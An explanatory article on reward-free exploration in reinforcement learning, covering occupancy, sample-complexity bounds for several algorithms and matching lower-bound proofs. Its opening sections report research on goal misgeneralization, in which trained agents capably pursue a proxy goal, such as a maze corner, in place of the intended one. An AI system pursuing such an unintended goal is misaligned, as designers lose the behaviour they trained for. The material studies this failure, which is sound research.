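# Reward-free exploration and the coverage needed to tell any two rewards apart

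## Exploration without a reward, and goals that agree in training

Reward-free exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Ordinarily the agent receives the reward from the start and uses it to guide exploration. In the reward-free version, the agent explores its environment first and the reward is specified only afterwards. The aim is to gather enough data for a planner to work out near-best behaviour for any reward without going back to the environment. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its present form in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their motive was that engineers often rewrite a reward many times before the agent behaves as they want, and rerunning a full learning algorithm for each version wastes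 a lot of data.

The subject also bears on an AI safety concern called goal misgeneralization. An agent can train on a correct reward, perform well, and still learn to pursue a different goal that coincided with the reward in training. This seems to happen because the agent rarely or never encountered situations in which the goal and the reward differ. Reward-free exploration is the part of reinforcement learning concerned with what it would take for an agent to encounter all such situations.

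### A mouse, two rooms and some definitions

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, A actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state, action and step. It may also have a reward between 0 and 1 for each state and action. An episode is a single run of H steps, and H is called the horizon. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each step.

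Suppose a mouse starts every episode in a hall with two doors. The left door always leads to a corner room. The right door sticks, so a mouse that tries it gets into the pantry with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends up in the corner room. The mouse chooses one door, spends one step in the room it reaches, and the episode ends. There are therefore S = 3 states, A = 2 actions and H = 2 steps. The pantry contains cheese, which gives a reward of 1 to a mouse that is there at step 2.

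The value of a policy is its expected total reward. Always choosing the right door has the best possible value, 0.8, while always choosing the left door has value 0 and tossing a coin has value 0.4. A policy's regret is how far its value falls short of the best, so these policies have regrets of 0, 0.8 and 0.4. A policy is ε-optimal if its regret is at most ε. For ε = 0.1, the mouse must choose the right door with probability at least 7/8. If the starting state varies between episodes, value and regret are averages over the starting states.

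One more quantity does most of the work in the theory. The occupancy of a state and action, at a given step, is the probability that the policy is in that state and takes that action then. For the coin-tossing mouse, the occupancy of the pantry at step 2 (adding up over the actions available there) is 0.4. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, write the value of a policy π under a reward r as a sum over steps h, states s and actions a:

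V(π; r) = Σ μ(h, s, a) · r(h, s, a)

Here μ is the occupancy under π. The environment enters only through μ and the designer's wishes only through r, which is why exploration can work without a reward. Once the mouse has tried the right door often enough to estimate the 0.8 probability well, a planner can compute the occupancy of any policy and then its value under any reward. If the estimate is 0.75, the computed value of any policy is off by at most 0.05 for any reward between 0 and 1. If the mouse has never tried the right door, the planner has to guess the probability, and the guess matters when the reward is for cheese in the pantry.

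### Explore first, hear the reward later

The protocol of Jin and colleagues has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent plays K episodes. It picks a policy for each one, the environment draws a starting state, and at every step the agent acts and sees the next state but receives no reward. It keeps only the record of states and actions. In the planning phase, the agent can no longer access the environment. It receives a complete reward function and must produce a near-optimal policy from the record alone. An adversary may choose the reward, and there may be any number of rewards, each chosen based on what happened with the earlier ones.

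The measure of success is the sample complexity, which is the smallest K that suffices. Because the data are random, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys such "probably approximately correct" guarantees, which state that the policy is within ε of the best with high probability.

The protocol is demanding because the reward can be chosen after the data is collected. An adversary could put the reward wherever the data is sparsest, so the agent has to gather enough data everywhere. The exception is states that are nearly out of reach whatever the agent does, which Jin and colleagues set aside. They define a state as δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. If the pantry door opened once in a million tries, cheese behind it could add no more than a millionth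 to the value of any policy, and a planner could ignore the pantry without much loss. In outline, their algorithm learns how to reach each state in turn, then collects data with the policies it has learned.

In a weaker version of the problem, called reward-agnostic exploration, the later reward comes from a limited list fixed in advance. The problem is even easier if the agent can also use the list while it explores. Chen and Zhang (2026) show in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that the amount of exploration needed then grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Neither version prepares an agent for a reward that is not on the list.

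### Go to the cheese, or go to the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) puts a mouse in a maze where every episode begins with a new level, meaning one arrangement of walls, cheese and starting position. The goal, which is the reward the designers intend, gives 1 for reaching the cheese. In most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a different reward, which gives 1 the first time the mouse reaches that corner, favours the same behaviour almost all the time. This second reward is a proxy, meaning a reward that favours the same behaviour as the goal in training but may favour very different behaviour elsewhere.

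If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants corners get the same rewards, however long training continues. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) study a simplified version of this task on an 11-by-11 grid. They note that, in this case, a mouse that takes a shortest path to the corner has zero regret, so training has nothing left to correct.

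*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The researchers trained agents in mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested them with the cheese placed at random. The agents ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. Under the paper's definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward. An agent that gets stuck against a wall has also failed to generalize, but it doesn't meet this definition because it no longer acts capably, and a designer will usually notice the failure.

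Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tighten the definition by requiring that the agent could have done the intended task in the new setting. They also stress that the feedback in training was correct, which separates the problem from the more familiar one of a badly written reward. Both definitions concern behaviour. Saying that the mouse "has the goal of reaching the corner" means that its behaviour fits that goal well, and does not imply that the network contains a representation of the corner.

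When two rewards agree in training, something else determines which one the agent learns to pursue. Langosco and colleagues expect it to be the one that is easier to learn, because it depends on simpler features or is received more often. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how agents choose, using more than 100 training sequences. They trained each agent to reach an object of one colour and shape, and trained some agents to reach a second object afterwards. They then offered each agent pairs of objects it had not been trained to choose between. The agents' choices generally depended more on shape than on colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. Which goal an agent learns is therefore far from random, even though the designer did not choose it.

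### What it would mean to cover everything

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace proxies to incomplete coverage of the environment in training, and reward-free exploration is a theory of complete coverage. Jin and colleagues remark, for another purpose, that a successful exploration strategy has to visit every significant state and action many times anyway, and that this experience would also suffice to learn a reward the agent observed along the way. Such an agent would know the goal's reward everywhere it can go. If a proxy gave the same reward in all those places, the formula for value implies that every policy would have nearly the same value under the proxy as under the goal, so confusing the two would do little harm. On this argument, full coverage rules out goal misgeneralization.

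The argument is good, but "coverage" has three meanings in it: the agent visits a state, it observes the reward there, and the state carries enough weight in training to change the policy. An agent can visit a state without observing its reward, and it can observe the reward without the state affecting the policy.

The theorems are about visiting states, but the agent's policy only partly determines which states it can visit. The environment sets the starting state, which in the maze includes the cheese's position, and no policy can move the cheese. If every training level has the cheese in the corner, a maze with cheese in the middle is unreachable however small δ is, and even perfect exploration will yield no data about it. Steier contrasts reward-free exploration, where the agent builds its coverage up front, with learning from a fixed dataset, where it inherits whatever coverage the data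 happen to have. The exploring agent also inherits its coverage of levels, because the environment supplies them.

Observing the reward is a separate problem, because a reward can exist without anyone reporting it. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study environments in which a monitor sometimes hides the reward from the agent. For example, a human supervisor may go home, so that the agent stops getting feedback even though the task hasn't changed. In a small example, the agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but it can never see the reward for going left. However often it goes left, its data will be the same in either case, so no method can tell whether the snake or the treasure is there. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore settle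 for a cautious policy, which assumes the worst about rewards that stay hidden and so takes the gold. The two-phase protocol avoids this problem by giving the agent the whole reward function at the planning stage. Ordinary training has no such stage, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to assume that the reward is reliable in levels where the goal and proxy disagree, though they concede that a designer's reward may well be wrong in just such unusual cases.

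Weight is the least obvious of the three. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that does as well as possible in the other levels but earns nothing in these loses at most 0.01 on average. If ε is 0.01, the mouse is ε-optimal, even though the training data included correctly rewarded levels that expose its mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of levels in which the proxy does badly on the goal is no larger than ε, then some policy within ε of the best in training pursues the proxy throughout. The theorem doesn't show whether training will find such a policy, but in their corner maze it did. Standard training on randomly drawn levels continued to misgeneralize until about 10% of them had the cheese away from the corner.

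Shah and colleagues describe a similar case. Their agent gains a point for each apple it eats and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In 200-step episodes, the agent outlived the monsters and kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. In training it had earned points for apples and never for shields, so its experience contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, but moments without monsters were too rare for that information to affect what it learned. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which include plenty of such moments, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

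Even when a large share of training episodes distinguish the two goals, the agent may not learn the intended one at first. In a companion study, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) placed the cheese uniformly at random in about two thirds of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. If training had stopped before this last stage, the mouse would still have favored the corner, even though the cheese was placed at random in most episodes.

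The hope that coverage defeats proxies raises three questions. The first is how many episodes coverage takes. Jin and colleagues found that preparing for every reward takes more episodes than learning a single known one, by a factor of S, the number of states. Ridel and Cohen have since proved that the number of episodes must grow as S²AH³/ε² in the worst case, when transition probabilities may differ from step to step. An open grid of 11 by 11 cells, with the mouse and the cheese in different cells, already has 14,520 states, so S² alone exceeds 200 million. The second question is whether coverage excludes every proxy, or only those that differ from the goal in places the agent visits, with rewards it observes, often enough to matter. The third is how close practical training comes to such coverage in environments whose states nobody could list.

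## Proofs that one exploration phase can serve every reward

Proving that a certain number of episodes is enough requires an algorithm that provably works with that many. The earliest algorithm of this kind, from Fiechter's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (1994), predates the reward-free problem. Fiechter studied an agent that starts every run in the same state, can reset to that state at any time, and must find a policy that is probably within ε of the best. The agent had only one reward to learn, but it ignored that reward while exploring and went wherever its predictions might be furthest off for any policy and any reward. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues showed in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) that a variant of this algorithm solves the reward-free problem, though they believe Fiechter's original proof has a gap.

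The other forerunner is R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. An R-max agent assumes that any state it doesn't know well gives the highest possible reward, so it seeks those states out. Jin and colleagues adapted it to the reward-free problem by setting the reward of every well-known state to zero. A state counts as known, at a given step, once the agent has tried every action there m times. The agent's best plan is then always to reach an unknown state. Each visit to one adds to the counts, so these visits eventually become rare, and by then the agent can predict well enough to plan for any reward. However, the proof requires many episodes. The number grows as S²AH¹¹/(ε³p), where p is the probability of failure. Halving ε multiplies it by eight, and going from a 10% to a 1% chance of failure multiplies it by ten. With the later algorithms, halving ε multiplies the number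 of episodes by about four, and p enters only through its logarithm.

### Good predictions make good plans

Most of these proofs have a step in common. The agent uses its data to build an estimated model of the environment, and the planner finds the best policy in that model. Write V(π) for the true value of a policy π under some reward, and V̂(π) for its value in the estimated model. Let π* be the policy that is really best and π̂ the one that the planner picks. The regret of π̂ then splits into three parts:

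V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The first part is the model's error about the best policy, and the third is its error about the chosen policy. The middle part can't be positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. If the model is never off by more than ε/2, for any policy, the regret is therefore at most ε. (Jin and colleagues also allow for a planner that is only approximately right, which adds its own error to the middle part.)

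Take the mouse from the last section, and suppose the designer gives 1 for cheese in the pantry and 0.78 for choosing the left door. The right door is really worth 0.8, slightly more than the left. But if the mouse estimates the chance of getting through the right door at 0.75, it will choose the left one. The three parts of the regret are then 0.05, −0.03 and 0, which add up to 0.02. If the model is off by at most 0.05, the regret can't exceed 0.1.

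The model has to be accurate for every policy because the planner may pick any of them, including one the agent never tried. It also has to be accurate for every reward at once, because the reward is given only after exploration. The remaining step is to collect data that make the model this accurate.

### Rewarding one state at a time

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues gets around the missing reward by making up its own. It has five steps.

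1. For every state s and step h, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in s at step h, and 0 for everything else. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to reach s at step h. To look for it, the agent runs an existing learning algorithm called EULER for N₀ episodes, and keeps all N₀ policies that EULER used along the way.
2. It edits these policies so that they choose an action uniformly at random if they reach s at step h.
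3. It pools the policies for all S × H targets and plays N new episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the pool.
4. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each next state followed each state and action in the new episodes.
5. When the reward arrives, any standard planner can find a near-best policy in the estimated model.

The pool's coverage of a state at step h depends on λ, the highest probability with which any policy reaches the state at that step. EULER's error shrinks when little reward is available, and a state that is hard to reach offers little reward. Jin and colleagues show that if λ is at least δ, so that the state is δ-significant, about S²AH⁴/δ episodes are enough for the policies aimed at it to reach it with probability at least λ/2 on average. Choosing the action at random gives each action probability 1/A, and only one in every SH policies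 in the pool was aimed at this state. The new episodes therefore visit the state at step h, and take any given action there, with probability at least λ/(2SAH).

No policy has an occupancy above λ in that state, so the coverage ratio, the largest factor by which any policy's occupancy exceeds the data's, is at most 2SAH. For the mouse, with three states, two actions and two steps, this bound is 24. The best policy gets into the pantry with probability 0.8, so the data must contain each of the pantry's actions in at least one episode in 30.

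The guarantee weakens in larger environments. For the open 11-by-11 grid, which has 14,520 states and four moves, the bound on the coverage ratio is about 5.8 million if episodes last 50 steps. The proof rules out complete omission, but it allows some state and action to be millions of times rarer in the data than under the policy that favours it. A situation that distinguishes a goal from its proxy could be that rare in the data and still count as covered.

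### States too rare to matter

Jin and colleagues give no guarantee for states that aren't δ-significant, so they have to show that errors there have little effect on the estimated value of a policy. They write the gap between a policy's estimated and true value as a sum over steps. Each term is the error in predicting what comes next, weighted by how often the policy is in each state. An error at one state can shift the value by at most about H, the maximum reward in an episode. Each step has at most S insignificant states, and no policy reaches any of them with probability above δ, so over H steps these errors change the value by at most H²Sδ.

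Setting δ = ε/(2SH²) makes this ε/2, which leaves the other half of the allowed error for the significant states. For the mouse with ε = 0.1, δ is 1/240, so the planner needs no data on a room that the mouse would enter at most once in 240 episodes on average under any policy.

For the significant states, the coverage ratio limits the error even for a policy the agent never used, because that policy's occupancy is at most 2SAH times that of the data. Jin and colleagues prove that, averaged over the data, the squared prediction error after N episodes is of order H²S/N. Multiplying by 2SAH, taking the square root and summing over H steps gives a total error of order √(S²AH⁵/N). Bringing this below ε/2 takes about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

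One factor of S in this bound comes from the coverage ratio, since the agent has to spread its episodes over S states. The other comes from the prediction error. A later reward could assign any values to the next states, so the estimated probabilities have to give the right average for every possible assignment. The number of noticeably different assignments grows exponentially with S, and being right about all of them at once adds a factor proportional to the logarithm of that number, and therefore to S.

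When the reward must come from a list of length M, the second factor can shrink to log M. Chen and Zhang therefore note that a list stops helping once it has more than about e^S rewards. An agent with a longer list may as well prepare for every reward. The threshold is about 20 rewards for the three-state mouse and a number with more than 6,000 digits for the maze.

The count so far leaves out the episodes in which the agent learned to reach each state. There are SH targets, each needing about S²AH⁴/δ episodes, and substituting for δ gives a total of order S⁴AH⁷/ε. Theorists call this a lower-order term because it has ε in the denominator where the main term has ε², but it is smaller than the main term only if ε is below about 1/(S²H²), which is about two trillionths for the maze. At any accuracy a designer would realistically ask for, most of the episodes in the bound are for learning to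 reach states, and comparatively few are for measuring what happens in them.

### Going where the predictions could be most wrong

Jin and colleagues fix the number of episodes in advance, using a worst-case formula with unspecified constants. For this reason, Kaufmann and colleagues regarded the method as mostly theoretical and left it out of their simulations. Their own algorithm, RF-UCRL, calculates after every episode how large its model's error could still be, and stops when that bound is small enough.

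It does this with a number E(h, s, a) for each step, state and action. This number is an upper bound on the error in the predicted reward from that point on, whatever the policy and whatever the reward. Working backwards from the end of the episode, where E is zero, the agent computes

E(h, s, a) = the smaller of H − h and (H − h)·√(2β/n) + Σ P̂(s′)·max E(h+1, s′, b)

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s at step h, and P̂(s′) is the estimated probability that s′ comes next. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions b available there. The confidence term β grows roughly in proportion to S, and with the logarithm of 1/p.

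The first term of the sum covers mistakes about the next state. These shrink as 1/√n, like most sampling errors, and each can change the value estimate by at most H − h, the maximum reward still to come. The second term carries back errors that may arise at later steps. Taking the maximum over actions makes the bound hold for every policy, because no policy can accumulate more uncertainty than one that always picks the most uncertain action. An action the agent has never tried gets the highest possible value, H − h. The formula doesn't involve the reward, so the agent can compute the bound while exploring.

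In each state, the algorithm takes the action with the largest E. It stops exploring once the largest E in the starting state is at most ε/2. By the three-part argument, a planner can then find an ε-optimal policy for any reward.

For the mouse, nothing after step 2 matters, so E is zero in both rooms. In the hall, E is √(2β/n) for each door, and the mouse always tries the door it has tried less often. With ε = 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, it stops after about 20,800 tries of each door. If it knew that each door can lead to only two rooms, a textbook bound would allow it to stop after about 740. The formula requires more tries because it has to hold for any arrangement of rooms and after any number of episodes. Guarantees of this kind are often very conservative, even in tiny environments.

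The proof that RF-UCRL stops compares two rates of growth. While the agent is exploring, the bound in the starting state is above ε/2, so over T episodes these bounds add up to at least Tε/2. The agent keeps visiting the places that make the bound large, and each visit reduces their contribution, which lets Kaufmann and colleagues show that the sum is at most of order H²√(SATβ). This upper limit grows only as √T, up to logarithms, while the lower limit grows as T, so the agent must stop by the time T reaches about SAH⁴β/ε². For small ε this is S²AH⁴/ε², which improves on the main term in Jin and colleagues' bound by a factor of H and has no S⁴ term.

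Kaufmann and colleagues also tested RF-UCRL on a chain of 31 positions. The agent started in the middle and had 20 steps per episode, and each move had a 10% chance of going the wrong way. An agent that moved at random never reached the ends. RF-UCRL explored the whole chain, and afterwards it estimated the best achievable value almost as well as an agent that could sample any position. A third agent, which had access to the reward, spent most of its time on the right-hand side because the only reward was at that end, and it could have stopped much sooner.

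### A bonus that shrinks faster

The formula for E is more pessimistic than it needs to be. It allows for a mistake at every step that affects all the remaining reward, which gives H mistakes of size up to H. In *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) use the fact that this can't happen. An episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H², and that variance is the sum of the variances contributed by the individual steps. If an early step determines most of the outcome, little is left for later steps to determine.

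Theorists had already used this idea for learning a single known reward. It is hard to apply directly to the reward-free problem, because the variance at each step depends on the reward. Ménard and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the error by the square root of a product of two factors. The first is the total variance, which is at most H² for any reward. The second is a sum of terms proportional to 1/n along the path, which doesn't depend on the reward, so the agent needs to track only this factor.

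The RF-Express algorithm therefore computes W much as RF-UCRL computes E, but with a bonus of 15H²β/n instead of one proportional to 1/√n. It also multiplies the part passed back from later steps by 1 + 1/H to absorb some smaller errors. W behaves like a squared error, and the bound on the error itself is 3e√W + W, where e ≈ 2.718 and W is taken at its largest value in the starting state. The agent again follows the largest value, and it stops when the error bound is at most ε/2.

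The new bonus changes the agent's behavior as well as the proof. When the number of visits n to a state rises from 1 to 4, a bonus of 1/√n falls by half and a bonus of 1/n falls by three quarters. With the 1/n bonus, the agent therefore moves on from a state sooner and tries more of the others before coming back.

When ε is small, RF-Express needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, another factor of H fewer than RF-UCRL. This matches Ridel and Cohen's lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The RF-Express bound describes how the number of episodes grows with the size of the problem, but it isn't a usable estimate of that number, because the constant in front exceeds two million even before its own logarithmic factor.

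### One policy that covers all the others

Jin and colleagues have to build their data distribution from policies for SH different targets. Ridel and Cohen start from the simpler idea that a single policy covers all the others. Its occupancy μ* maximizes the sum of log μ(h, s, a) over all steps, states and actions. The logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so this policy can't neglect any action in any state at any step.

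A short calculation shows how good its coverage is. Take any other policy, with occupancy μ, and suppose that the agent follows it in a small fraction t of episodes and follows the first policy in the rest. The occupancy is then (1 − t)μ* + tμ. As t increases from zero, the sum of logarithms starts to change at the rate

Σ (μ − μ*)/μ* = Σ μ/μ* − SAH

because each of the SAH terms contributes μ/μ* − 1. This rate can't be positive, since μ* already gives the largest possible sum. So for every policy,

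Σ μ/μ* ≤ SAH

None of the ratios is negative, so none of them can exceed SAH, and the coverage ratio is half the 2SAH of Jin and colleagues. The inequality is also stronger than a limit on each ratio separately, because it limits their total. A policy that visits one state far more often than μ* does must visit other states less. (Combinations that no policy can reach have to be left out, since their logarithm would be minus infinity.)

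The mouse can reach six combinations: two doors in the hall, and two actions in each of two rooms. The sum of logarithms is largest when the mouse chooses the right door 57% of the time and picks its action in each room at random. For a mouse that always goes left and always takes the same action in the corner room, the ratios are 2.32 for the door and 3.68 for the room, which add up to 6. For a mouse that always goes right and always takes the same action in each room, the ratios are 1.75 for the door, 3.51 for the pantry and 0.74 for the corner, which also add up to 6.

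Finding μ* exactly would require knowing the transition probabilities, which the agent is trying to learn. Ridel and Cohen approximate it with a single run of an online learning algorithm, a type designed for rewards that change between episodes. The invented reward for each combination of step, state and action is 1/(c + N), where N is the number of visits so far and c is a constant, so combinations the agent has visited often earn little reward. The algorithm adjusts the policy slightly after each episode, and the average of all the policies becomes the exploration policy.

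The proof bounds the total invented reward the agent can collect. Successive visits to the same combination give rewards of 1/c, 1/(c+1), 1/(c+2) and so on, which sum to at most about log T over T episodes. There are SAH combinations, so the agent's total reward is at most of order SAH·log T. The online algorithm guarantees that no fixed policy would have collected much more.

Suppose a fixed policy has occupancy μ in a combination where the agent's average occupancy was μ̄. The agent visited that combination about μ̄T times in T episodes, so the reward there never fell much below 1/(μ̄T), and the fixed policy would have earned at least about μ/μ̄ from it over the same number of episodes. Summing over all combinations shows that Σ μ/μ̄ is at most SAH times logarithmic factors, which is nearly the guarantee for μ*.

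The argument works only if the agent has visited the combination reasonably often, so Ridel and Cohen, like Jin and colleagues, treat rare cases separately. Ridel and Cohen define a combination's significance by how often the exploration policy visits it, and prove that no policy spends much time in combinations that the exploration policy rarely visits.

Finding the exploration policy takes about S²AH⁴/ε episodes, compared with S⁴AH⁷/ε in the method of Jin and colleagues. It takes fewer because all the data go into a single run, whereas the older method uses SH learners that each start from nothing. The agent then plays the exploration policy to collect its main dataset, which takes about S²AH³/ε² episodes if the data must serve every reward, or SAH³/ε² if the reward will come from a list of moderate length. The planner is pessimistic. It subtracts a penalty wherever data are scarce, so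 it avoids policies that look good only because the agent has little data on them.

Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that RF-Express has the better bound for the fully reward-free problem, since it has no second term. Their algorithm's advantage is with lists of rewards, where the bound for the best earlier method, by Li, Yan, Chen and Fan, had a second term of S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε. That term would be much larger than the first in almost any realistic case. Chen and Zhang have since removed the second term, but only for an agent that can consult the list while it explores.

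### Why not just maximize entropy?

A more obvious way to cover an environment is to visit all its states as evenly as possible. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) gave the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee for this. The algorithm aims to maximize entropy, the sum of −d(s)·log d(s) over all states, where d(s) is the share of time spent in state s. Entropy is largest when all the shares are equal. The algorithm builds up a mixture of policies. In each round, it estimates how often the current mixture visits each state, assigns higher rewards to less-visited states, uses a planner to find a good policy for those rewards, and adds it to the mixture with a small weight.

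However, a state with a share of 0.001 contributes only about 0.007 to the entropy, so a policy can skip that state completely and still score close to the maximum. Skipping it would make the sum of logarithms fall to minus infinity. Hazan and colleagues remark that their method can also maximize other quantities, including the average of log d(s) over all states, and that this may force more even coverage. This average is essentially Ridel and Cohen's objective, applied to states only. The calculation with t works for it too, so a policy that maximized it exactly would have good coverage.

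The algorithm only gets close to the maximum, and Jin and colleagues worked out how close it has to get. Suppose another policy visits a certain state more than 4S times as often as the mixture does. Adding that policy to the mixture with a weight of 1/(4S) would at least roughly double the state's share. This would raise the share's logarithm by about 0.7, and the average over all S states by about 0.7/S. The other states would lower the average by at most about 0.25/S. So a serious gap in coverage may leave room for an improvement of less than 0.5/S, and an algorithm with a larger error than that might not find it.

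The error therefore has to be of order 1/S. Jin and colleagues assume that the method needs a number of episodes proportional to S²A divided by the cube of the error, which comes to S⁵A. They say this many episodes would be sufficient but may not be necessary, because a sharper analysis might lower the figure. Ridel and Cohen, citing the same calculation, describe S⁵ as a requirement, which the calculation doesn't show. The figure could also be too low. For entropy itself, Hazan and colleagues prove a bound with a second term, S³ divided by the sixth power of the error, which arises because they have to smooth the logarithm near zero. Jin and colleagues leave out this term, which would come to S⁹ with an error of 1/S. Nobody has proved either that maximum-entropy exploration is this inefficient or that it matches the methods designed for reward-free exploration.

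### What the guarantees cost

The table gives the number of episodes after which each algorithm is sure to be ready for any reward. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the probability of failure.

| Algorithm | What guides exploration | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| R-max without a reward, as analysed by Jin and colleagues | Escaping from known states | S²AH¹¹/ε³ |
| Jin and colleagues | An invented reward for each state and step | S²AH⁵/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε |
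| RF-UCRL, by Kaufmann and colleagues | Largest possible error, with a bonus of 1/√n | S²AH⁴/ε² |
| RF-Express, by Ménard and colleagues | Largest possible squared error, with a bonus of 1/n | S²AH³/ε² |
| Ridel and Cohen | One run with rewards of 1/(c + N) | S²AH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε |

Since 2020, the bounds have improved only in the horizon and the second term, and the factor of S² remains. Steier compares this with learning one reward at a time, which takes about SAH³/ε² episodes for each. By the RF-Express bound, a single reward-free phase takes fewer episodes in total once a designer wants to try more than about S rewards. That means more than three rewards for the mouse with two doors, and more than 14,520 for the 11-by-11 maze, which is more than most designers will ever try.

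## Proofs of how many episodes any method needs

Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can remove the factor of S² from these bounds. This kind of proof, called a lower bound, has to cover even algorithms that nobody has invented yet. To do so, it describes a family of environments that an agent can't tell apart without a lot of data, where a plan that works well in one environment works badly in another.

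### A hall with many rooms

The building block of the proof is a larger version of the hall with two doors. A mouse starts in a hall with A doors, and each door can lead to any of 2n rooms, where the mouse then stays. For each door, half of the rooms have probability (1 + η)/(2n) each and the other half have probability (1 − η)/(2n) each, where η is a small bias. With 1,000 rooms and η = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.0011 and 0.0009. The mouse knows everything about the building except which rooms are more likely for each door.

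Suppose the reward is 1 in the 500 rooms that the blue door favours and 0 in the others. The blue door is then worth 0.55, and a red door whose favoured rooms are unrelated to these is worth about 0.5. To compare the doors, the mouse only has to count how often each one led to a rewarded room. After about 100 tries, the typical sampling error in that frequency is 0.05, the same size as the difference between the doors, and a few hundred more tries are enough to tell which is better. The number of tries needed doesn't depend on the number of rooms. It also doesn't change if the designer announces the reward after the exploration, as long as the reward was chosen independently of the data, because the mouse can count from its record.

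The difficulty is that the mouse must be right about every reward at once. After 100 tries of each door, we can change the same reward to 0 in every room the blue door has led to, and to 1 in every room only the red door has led to. This changes about a tenth of the rooms, so the blue door is still better by nearly 0.04. But in the record, the blue door has never led to a reward and the red door nearly always has, so a planner that relies on this record will choose the red door. To avoid such mistakes, the mouse needs enough data to see the bias in individual rooms. For a single room, the sampling error shrinks to the size of the bias only after about 2n/η² = 100,000 tries.

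The mouse needs most of those tries to measure probabilities. After about 7,500 tries, a door has typically led to each of the 1,000 rooms at least once, so the mouse has seen every room long before it can plan for whichever reward it is given.

### Reading the answer off the plans

The example shows how one simple planner fails. To show that every planner fails without enough data, Jin and colleagues decode the hidden biases from the planner's answers.

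1. For each door, they draw up M candidate lists of favoured rooms, of which one, chosen at random, is true. The lists are nearly unrelated, so any two of them agree about between 45% and 55% of the rooms. There is space for a great many such lists, and M can grow exponentially with n.
2. They build a reward from one candidate list for the red door and one for the blue door. It is 1 in rooms on both lists, 2/3 in rooms on the red list only, 1/3 in rooms on the blue list only, and 0 elsewhere.
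3. If the red list is true, the red door is worth about 1/2 + η/3, and no other door is worth more than about 1/2 + η/6. If the red list is false and the blue list is true, the blue door is worth about 1/2 + η/6 and the red door only about 1/2.
4. They pair the red list with every candidate list for every other door. Near-optimal policies prefer the red door in all these cases only if the red list is true.

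We can therefore work out the true list for every door from a planner that does well on all these rewards. The planner's data must contain enough information to pick out each list from M candidates. By a standard result called Fano's inequality, that amount of information is proportional to log M, and so to n. One try of a door gives at most about η² of information, so the mouse needs on the order of n/η² tries of each door. Since the bias η is proportional to the regret ε that the designer will accept, the total for all doors is of order nA/ε².

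Jin and colleagues point out that the factor of S in earlier lower bounds usually came from the agent having to learn what happens from many states. Here the agent has to learn about only one state, and the factor comes from the number of possible next states.

### A tree of halls

The other factor of S comes from having many halls. The mouse now starts at the top of a branching corridor, where one action always takes it left and the others always take it right. The corridor leads down to n halls, which all open onto the same 2n rooms, but each hall's doors have their own lists of favoured rooms. The building has fewer than 4n states, so n can be at least S/8. With 100 states, there is space for 16 halls and 32 rooms.

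Each reward now also gives 1 for being in one particular hall. The biases are so small that no choice of door elsewhere could make up for missing this, so a near-optimal policy must go to that hall at least half the time and choose well among the doors there. Any hall could be the one with this reward. The mouse passes through only one hall per episode and learns nothing there about the doors of the other halls. It therefore needs on the order of nA/ε² episodes for each of the n halls, or on the order of S²A/ε² in total.

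One factor of S is the number of places where the mouse may have to choose, and the other is the number of places where each choice may lead. The upper bound has two matching factors, one from spreading episodes over S states and one from predicting S possible next states.

The bound depends on the horizon H because the mouse stays in its room until the episode ends and collects that room's reward at every step. A bias of order ε/H at the door is therefore enough to change the total reward by about ε. Replacing ε with ε/H gives the full bound, S²AH²/ε².

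Jin and colleagues state this result for ε up to 1/4 and for episodes long enough to reach the bottom of the tree. It applies even to algorithms that may fail half the time, and to policies that use randomness or remember the whole episode. The number of episodes is averaged over random choices of the lists, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusually hard cases in the family.

### Doors that change with time

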